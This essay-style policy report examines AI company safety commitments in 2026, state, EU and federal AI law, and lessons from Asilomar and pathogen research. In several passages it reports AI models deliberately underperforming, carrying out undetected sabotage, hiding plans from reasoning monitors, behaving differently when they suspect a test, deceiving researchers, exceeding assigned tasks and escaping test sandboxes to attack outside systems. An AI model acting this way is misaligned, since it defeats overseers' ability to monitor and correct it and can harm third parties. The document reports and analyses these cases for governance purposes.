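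Altman presented the slowdown as a matter of principle, writing that "we always said we would take action" if abilities outpaced safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious company, which had just said its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had discovered unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It had also gone from an ordinary account to full control of a well-defended operating system. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Irregular, the outside testing firm, saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, but still agrees with the rating. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's result as a reason to avoid the stricter rules, but it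 did not.

The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The framework allowed the release if safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, but it sets no figure for what is sufficient, so OpenAI's leaders had to judge for themselves. They initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten such requests would have about a 59 percent chance of getting past the model at least once. OpenAI therefore depended on separate filters and monitors to catch what the model let through.

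Those monitors had become less reliable in one respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI's main reassurance was that Astra behaved better without such instructions. In a test modeled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

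Mowshowitz found the zero alarming. He thought Astra had probably recognized the trap, which would mean that the test showed only how it behaves when it expects to be caught. OpenAI's own figures give his view some support. On tasks taken from ordinary use, Astra's output described the task as a test 9.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. On September 9 OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. A model that really was better behaved would probably produce the same numbers, and nobody yet has a test that separates the two explanations well.

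OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on August 28. It later said that a new internal model, in training since that date, was already outperforming all earlier models on its benchmarks. Mowshowitz concluded that a pause does little to slow a company that can move ahead so quickly afterward. That is a fair criticism of pausing to gain time, though OpenAI had paused mainly to repair its security, which needed only weeks.

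### GPT-6.1 shelved, GPT-6.2 released

OpenAI's next decision went further than its written rules required. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that on September 28 the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a similar report in the *New York Times*.

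The framework has no threshold for deceptiveness. For a model with High or Critical abilities, OpenAI must have a case that its safeguards would withstand any tendency the model has to undermine them. It can base that case on close monitoring or restricted access as well as on the model's good behavior. OpenAI could have tried to argue that monitoring made GPT-6.1 Astra safe enough. It chose not to, although the model was expected to be much better at working without human help, which customers would have paid for.

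This is the strongest evidence against the view that safety commitments simply weaken over time, though the circumstances made restraint easier. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell. Three days earlier, it had disclosed that another agent had escaped onto the internet. Releasing a model known to deceive its makers would have been difficult to defend that week. Because OpenAI applied this standard at its own discretion, it could also lower it later without changing a published rule.

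OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The framework again required safeguards sufficient for the model's abilities, but OpenAI could reuse those it had built for GPT-6 Astra where they were still suitable. OpenAI said that month that the stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The dates suggest that customers got a new flagship two to six weeks later than they would have if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October as planned. That delay matters in a market where rivals release models every few weeks, but it is short compared with the months that testers once had for GPT-4.

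*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI may have been judging whether each new model behaved at least as well as the last one it had accepted, much as NASA's reviewers did with the shuttle. That standard would at least keep overall behavior from getting worse. But OpenAI had already accepted a model that was harder to monitor when it accepted GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported this result and released the model.

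## Attempts to turn company promises into law

No outside rule made OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A company's promise becomes binding only when somebody outside the company can enforce it. The enforcer needs access to the facts and the power to impose a penalty larger than the gain from breaking the rule. The duty must be clear enough to check and must survive a change in company policy. In the 1970s NIH met most of these conditions for universities, because it could withhold their grants, but almost none for companies.

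### SB 1047

California nearly enacted such a law in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining when the developer would do so. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

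The state attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal and that the bill might drive engineers out of the state. Supporters included the advocacy group Encode Justice, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and more than 100 employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic objected to early versions that would have let the state penalize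 developers before any harm occurred. After Wiener narrowed that power and dropped a proposed new regulator, the company told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. That is a fair point, but it probably does not explain the veto, because the law Newsom signed a year later used the same computing threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with large revenues. The new law left out the bill's shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and ban on unreasonably risky releases.

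### What SB 53 requires

Wiener also wrote the second bill, SB 53. *Artificial intelligence models*, the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lists three advocacy groups as sponsors, including Encode. Anthropic endorsed the bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework. The law took effect in January 2026.

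*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the danger of a model evading oversight inside the company. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

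The words "comply with" turn a company's promise into a legal duty. Under this part of the law, only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, for up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which these rules begin to apply, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably deter a company more than the fine.

Under SB 53, a company can still amend its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it needs nobody's approval, and the law sets no minimum for what the framework must promise. A company can therefore openly withdraw a promise without penalty, although it can be penalized for quietly breaking one. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause would have met the publication requirement, because the company released the new text and its reasons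 together.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if it fell into the deception category, which is vaguer than the others.

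OpenAI has since asked for a broader rule that would require developers to promptly notify any organization whose protected systems their models break into during testing (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that a company cannot remove by revising its own policy. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware.

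These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to define in advance which risks they consider acceptable, and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks stay within those limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show another way that it meets Article 55. A signatory may rewrite its framework, but must send the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. It still has a duty to reduce systemic risk, whatever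 the new version contains.

The company still makes the first judgment about what is acceptable. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Nolan quotes OpenAI as saying that the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype "never intended for public release". Article 55 therefore probably did not cover that attack, the most serious containment failure so far.

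### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* specifically for these laws. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the European code. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate policy, which it said included practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic had done something similar in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

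The division affects which promises California can enforce. OpenAI promises in the Preparedness Framework to halt development at the Critical level. In the legal document, it says that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable and may approve continued development of one whose risks are acceptable. That document has no equivalent rule about halting. A state lawyer could argue that the two documents form one framework, since OpenAI says that together they describe its practices, but the company has still made it harder to sue over a broken promise to halt.

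In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had complied with the law.

Keeping two documents is defensible, because a company's lawyers would remove the ambitious parts of a safety policy if every ambition in it could lead to a lawsuit. But it also means that the strictest promises remain the easiest to break.

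OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the new framework covers it again because the European code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation. The coverage is weak, since OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

OpenAI wrote in the framework that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress (outgoing network traffic) by default". Two days before the framework was published, one of the company's agents had reached the internet from a supposedly closed environment. A court might have to decide whether having a barrier is enough to comply with such a sentence, or whether the barrier must also work.

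### Campaign money and the fight over state laws

AI companies and investors spent heavily on elections to influence who would write the next rules. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its largest backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. The group wants one national policy instead of many state laws. It first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's version of SB 53. Meta put about $65 million into separate groups for state elections.

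The other side also received money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Direct lobbying of the federal government cost less. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on it, while Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying across all issues, including AI.

Congress meanwhile tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. When the idea returned that November, 36 state and territorial attorneys general from both parties, including California's, wrote to oppose it. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, because an executive order could not repeal them.

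Supporters of overriding state AI laws next offered some regulation in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act followed in July and would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that by mid-September no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The DNA bills of the 1970s had stalled partly over the same question of whether local rules could be stricter than national ones.

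Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is simply for or against regulation. Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI wanted mandatory federal rules, and he endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and outside evaluators could certify themselves.

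Anthropic had some reason to want a judge involved, because in June the government had forced it to shut down two models over what Anthropic considered a minor flaw. But besides protecting the company from arbitrary orders, the draft would have prevented the department from ever setting safety standards for models, even as the company warned that the risks were growing. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the section on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

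### "Pacing the Frontier"

While Congress was debating these bills, AI companies' own employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their request, "Pacing the Frontier", was published on July 28, 2026, and none of the bills yet covered what it asked for. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first count of signatures, which passed 1,200 within about a day. The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The tools would provide the verification that conditional promises to slow down depend on, and no company can easily build them alone.

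The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn figures, that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

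Critics asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The letter partly addresses this by calling for an international effort, but it does not explain how to get China to join. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the leaders who signed "could just stop". Both companies paused some work that summer, which weakens his objection, but the pauses lasted only weeks. Others suspected established companies of trying to keep out new competitors. Nate Soares, who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter badly understated the danger.

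Anthropic and OpenAI attached different conditions to slowing down. Anthropic had pledged in June to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In its August account of its own pause, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for developers to do this together, as Nolan reported. The word "lawful" matters because competitors who agree to limit development may be breaking antitrust law. Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard, and that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until this was safe. OpenAI could meet that condition without its rivals, but it also decides when the condition applies.

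Legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws wanted the companies to act without waiting for the federal government. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues called for a pacing agreement that the laboratories would negotiate jointly and outsiders could verify, but they did not present it as a substitute for legislation. A statement from five state legislators cannot protect companies from federal antitrust law, so the laboratories would still need federal help or very careful legal advice.

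### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws that are much older and broader than SB 53, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. The unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so it can apply to a safety promise in any company document if the promise misleads the public.

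Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested its models under strict control, but that it broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

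OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. Other companies' failures may show that the problem is hard, but they are a poor defense against a claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

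The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, OpenAI's two legal entities would together owe at most $400,000. If it instead counted each person it found OpenAI had misled, the total might be very large. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders requiring it to change its practices. Such an order could make some of OpenAI's August controls compulsory, and OpenAI would then need a judge's permission to relax them.

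It would bind only OpenAI. Four advocacy groups have filed a separate lawsuit that also names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost their own money or property, which is harder for an advocacy group than for a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into.

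Lawsuits over misleading promises also give companies an unintended incentive to promise less, since a company can reduce its legal risk that way instead of by being more careful.

### Three federal proposals

By December 2026 members of Congress had made three serious proposals that would set duties directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would remain in force.

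| Proposal | Releasing a model | Developing a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organizations evaluate models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | No direct limit on pace |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before release | No direct limit on pace |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies test models against federal standards | Government may limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |

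All three would affect promises about release, such as OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a model without sufficient safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would still largely decide which safeguards were sufficient, unless the government blocked the model. The MONITOR Act would take the final decision to release a model away from the company, though Anthropic, for example, could still withhold a model like Mythos Preview.

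Only the SAFE AI Act would apply to promises about development. Its limits on growth could impose something like the pause that Anthropic no longer promises, or the halt that OpenAI promises at the Critical level. They would bind every covered company at once, which would remove Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would give companies a financial reason to keep their sandboxes closed, though it would not require them to run tests offline.

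The SAFE AI Act was also the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer, and it had just one. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost as soon as the act passed, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would remain free to rewrite most of their promises until July 2028.

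## How well the recombinant DNA comparison fits AI

Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a touchstone. New technologies from gene editing to AI have each prompted the question "Is this another Asilomar moment?" In January 2017, AI researchers went to Asilomar for their own conference, according to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The 1975 meeting may be a good model for agreeing on precautions but a poor one for keeping them once they become expensive.

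### What writers have taken from Asilomar

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), written for a Berkeley institute that studies risks from advanced AI, makes the most detailed comparison. Grace wanted to know whether anyone had ever succeeded at something that looked as unpromising as AI safety did then. After talking to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, she chose six features that made AI safety look unpromising.

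Four of the six features fitted Asilomar fairly well. The danger was new, though less so than with AI, and hard to reason about. Scientists could not safely learn from their mistakes, and most of the precautions would have been useless if the danger was not real. The other two features did not fit. Many leading biologists were worried about recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, while people working on AI risk were mostly preparing for dangers at least 15 years away.

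Both gaps have since narrowed. By 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development, and AI agents had broken into real companies. Asilomar therefore fits AI better by Grace's criteria than it did when she wrote. But she chose those criteria to measure how hard it is to prepare for a danger, rather than how hard it is to keep a commitment.

Others have drawn stronger conclusions. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites Grace's study and says that the Asilomar measures "proved effective". Scientists did follow them, but Grace concludes that the conference probably averted no disaster, because the dangers turned out to be close to nonexistent. At the fiftieth anniversary, Imperiale and Casadevall's *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025) called the result "a remarkable success story" and a precedent for new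 challenges in biology, while accepting that the original fears had been greatly overstated. *Taking responsibility*, written for the same anniversary, is much more critical and argues that letting scientists govern themselves protected their autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust.

An analogy can be useful even when it fits badly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, and finds that such comparisons can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed, and make radical proposals easier to consider. The comparison with Asilomar can do the same for AI if people know which differences matter.

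### Where the technologies differ

NIH provided most of biologists' funding, and Grace thinks its cooperation was plausibly quite important in getting them to follow the Guidelines. No agency has similar leverage over AI companies, which raise money from investors and customers. But funding does not fully explain compliance. Scientists observed the 1974 moratorium although no funder enforced it, and Grace writes that companies later followed the Guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. She credits their strong incentives and larger safety budgets. One incentive was that drug companies needed FDA approval to sell their products. An American AI company generally needs nobody's approval to release a model, and this probably matters more than where its money comes from.

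The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that a voluntary consensus was easier to reach in the 1970s because the field was small and competition less intense. There are fewer leading AI companies than there were laboratories able to splice genes in 1975, which should make agreement easier, but each company has far more to lose by waiting than those laboratories did.

Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. Biologists could feed K-12 to animals or people and see whether it survived, and the result would still be useful years later because laboratories were using much the same strain. An AI company replaces its models every few months, and a new model may have abilities that the old one lacked. AI tests are easier to repeat, though. Researchers can run a test thousands of times, or restart a model partway through an attack and change what it sees, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, whereas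 nobody could replay an epidemic. Even so, a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it.

An AI agent can work on escaping containment much more directly than a weakened bacterium can, by reading error messages, trying another route and combining several flaws. The bacterium does not look for a way out of the laboratory, though evolution can have a similar effect by chance, since a large culture contains many mutants and selection favors any that survive better. Grace also notes that the weakened strains were less crippled than biologists had believed.

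This makes it harder to rely on layers of protection. Suppose each of two barriers fails once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. But if an agent that gets through the first barrier has an even chance of getting through the second, both fail once in 2,000 attempts.

Bacteria copy themselves, so the ease of copying model weights doesn't fully distinguish the two cases. But an escaped bacterium has to find food and compete with its neighbors, and χ1776 was designed to fail at both. A stolen file of model weights can sit on a disk indefinitely without deteriorating. The main obstacle to using it is the expensive chips a large model needs, which a government or large company can afford but most individuals can't. A model trained without certain dangerous material, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was, may be the closest equivalent to a weakened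 host.

Commercial interest came later in biology than in AI. A few companies took part in discussions around Asilomar, but Genentech did not exist until 1976. Paul Berg, who led the 1974 call for a moratorium, told Grace that the prospect of commercial products later made people lose interest in banning the research. He advised publicly funded scientists to find common cause with the public before companies become involved. By the time OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their capability thresholds in 2023, it was too late to follow this advice, because both were already selling access to their models. OpenAI published its 2018 charter and withheld GPT-2 earlier, when much less money was at stake.

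Scientists can resent precautions even when they have no product to sell. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, on tumor viruses, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and slow progress against cancer, and said that "it behooves us to accept some risk" (quoted in Yi). Rules can also help an industry. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local DNA regulations around Boston enabled commercial biotechnology.

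### What Asilomar left out

At the opening session in 1975, David Baltimore, one of the organizers, announced that the conference would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or the use of gene splicing in weapons. Both were among outsiders' greatest worries. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, says that the public often saw recombinant DNA as the start of the human engineering that writers had predicted since the 1960s, although the scientists had quite different aims.

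The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, complained that the participants focused on experiments they wanted to do and did not consider commercial uses or misuse. His complaint about commerce looks justified, because the resulting rules did not bind companies. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson was absent. Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, could have helped the participants understand that threat.

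Letting scientists judge their own work was also a problem. Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer noticed that colleagues tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, whose telephone call had started the controversy, told an interviewer that he would probably have rationalized away his concerns if his own research had been at stake. An AI company faces the same temptation when it judges whether its own model is safe enough to release, and it has more money at stake.

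Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. Berg said the participants had no control over germ warfare, and it seemed better to deal with the immediate problem than with every ethical dilemma genetics might raise. A similar process for stem cells later failed because the main disagreements were not scientific. Governments were also dealing with weapons elsewhere, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect on March 26, 1975, a month after Asilomar, but had no means of verification.

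The anniversary meeting in February 2025 tried a broader approach. The historian Luis Campos and the biologist Drew Endy brought together 300 people from six continents, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists AI, biological weapons and the release of organisms beyond conventional containment among the agenda topics. Participants wrote separate "entreaties", each of which needed endorsements from at least 10 percent of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, criticized the meeting for failing to produce a joint statement.

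The contrast with 1975, when all but a handful of participants backed a single statement, gives Berg and Baltimore only limited support, because the 2025 participants had no moratorium to end and no agency waiting to adopt their conclusions.

AI developers would find it hard to keep their scope this narrow. Biologists could write rules for handling *E. coli* without discussing weapons, but AI companies' capability thresholds are largely about weapons and cyberattacks. A technical agreement on isolating test environments might still be possible, but it would leave open who should have access to the most capable models and whether anyone should build them.

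### Judging the rules by what happened

Nobody is known to have suffered the harm the biologists feared, but this is weak evidence that they overreacted. Grace points out that someone can reasonably ask for precautions while thinking that a disaster is unlikely. Suppose that in 1975 one biologist put the chance of serious harm at 5 percent and another put it at 0.1 percent. A harmless outcome had a 95 percent chance under the first estimate and a 99.9 percent chance under the second, which is only about 1.05 times as high. The fact that no harm occurred is therefore very little evidence about which estimate was more reasonable in 1975.

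The rules might also have prevented an accident. That is hard to believe for ordinary E. coli K-12 experiments, which caused no known harm after NIH exempted them, but it remains possible for the experiments that NIH banned. Grace reported that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better, and found no strong argument for safety that people had clearly missed at the time.

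A harmless outcome does not prove that the rules were good, either, because they might have been too weak if the danger had been real. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. Those precautions would halve the harm if the organisms caused a brief stomach ache, but would delay disaster by only about a month if the first outbreak would destroy civilization. Similarly, a sandbox that stops half of all breaches is worth having against AI agents that steal test answers, but it would offer little protection against a model that could cause an irreversible catastrophe the first time it got out.

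### The pause in virus research

Research that makes viruses more dangerous is a useful check because it involves the same profession and main funder as recombinant DNA, but its rules have mostly become stricter. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the dispute over this research to two studies of H5N1 bird flu that a government advisory board reviewed in late 2011. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The researchers had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu.

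The advisory board asked the journals to omit details that might help someone misuse the work, then reversed itself in March 2012. Meanwhile, the leaders of the two studies and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on making H5N1 more transmissible and later extended it to a year. They defended the safety of their research throughout. When they called for it to resume, they pointed partly to rules that NIH was drafting, much as the biologists at Asilomar had ended their moratorium by agreeing on safeguards.

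The rules that followed in February 2013 had seven conditions. Epstein thinks the most important was that the altered virus could also evolve naturally. Otherwise, scientists might create a disease that would never have threatened anyone without their work.

| Date | Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Researchers paused work to make H5N1 more transmissible | Public dispute over the ferret studies |
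| January 2013 | They ended the pause | New rules in place or nearly ready |
| October 2014 | US government stopped new funding for making flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | Accidents at government laboratories |
| December 2017 | Funding resumed with an extra review | Government had adopted a new policy |
| May 2025 | NIH began suspending or ending projects | Presidential order |
| July 2026 | US government banned funding for seven kinds of research | Policy required by the same order |

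Laboratory accidents led to tighter rules in 2014. That year, government laboratories sent out live anthrax instead of inactivated samples, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a milder bird flu with H5N1. The U.S. Government (2014) cited "recent U.S. biosafety incidents" as part of the reason for reviewing the research when it announced the funding pause in October. None of the accidents involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous, but they were relevant because they showed that some of the best-equipped laboratories in the country could lose track of dangerous material. AI companies had more direct evidence in 2026, because the breaches came from the same kind of testing that the companies then restricted.

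The government released another set of rules for dangerous research three weeks before the pause. Epstein notes that it had published a draft in 2013, before the accidents, so the timing of the release doesn't by itself show that the accidents prompted the rules.

The government expected to finish its review in less than a year, but it took 38 months. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported the end of the pause that December. The AI companies' pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks. One reason for the difference is that the government had tied the end of its pause to the adoption of a new policy, so researchers could not restart whenever they were ready. The head of a funding agency could make an exception only for work urgently necessary for public health or national security.

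The rules did not tighten at every step. A 2024 policy covered more kinds of research than earlier policies, but Epstein criticizes it for dropping the condition that an altered virus could plausibly arise in nature.

A suspected accident also influenced the latest restrictions. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that COVID-19 increased long-standing fears about laboratory escapes, though people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or animals. NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

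The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Huxiu quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy was so uncertain that it could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. A representative of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should spend more on safe facilities and training instead.

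Virus research probably followed a different course from recombinant DNA because reassuring evidence was harder to get. Scientists could show that E. coli K-12 survived poorly in the gut and then run millions of experiments without harm. They cannot safely test whether an altered flu virus would cause a human pandemic, and years without an escape would not rule out a rare one that killed millions. The most dangerous AI systems may resemble the altered viruses more than K-12 in this respect, even though ordinary AI failures are easy to test for.

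Like the DNA rules in 1976, the virus rules still restrict only research that the government funds. Institutions that take federal money must now report dangerous work paid for by others, but they are only "strongly encouraged" to develop plans to stop it. The policy also generally exempts purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern.
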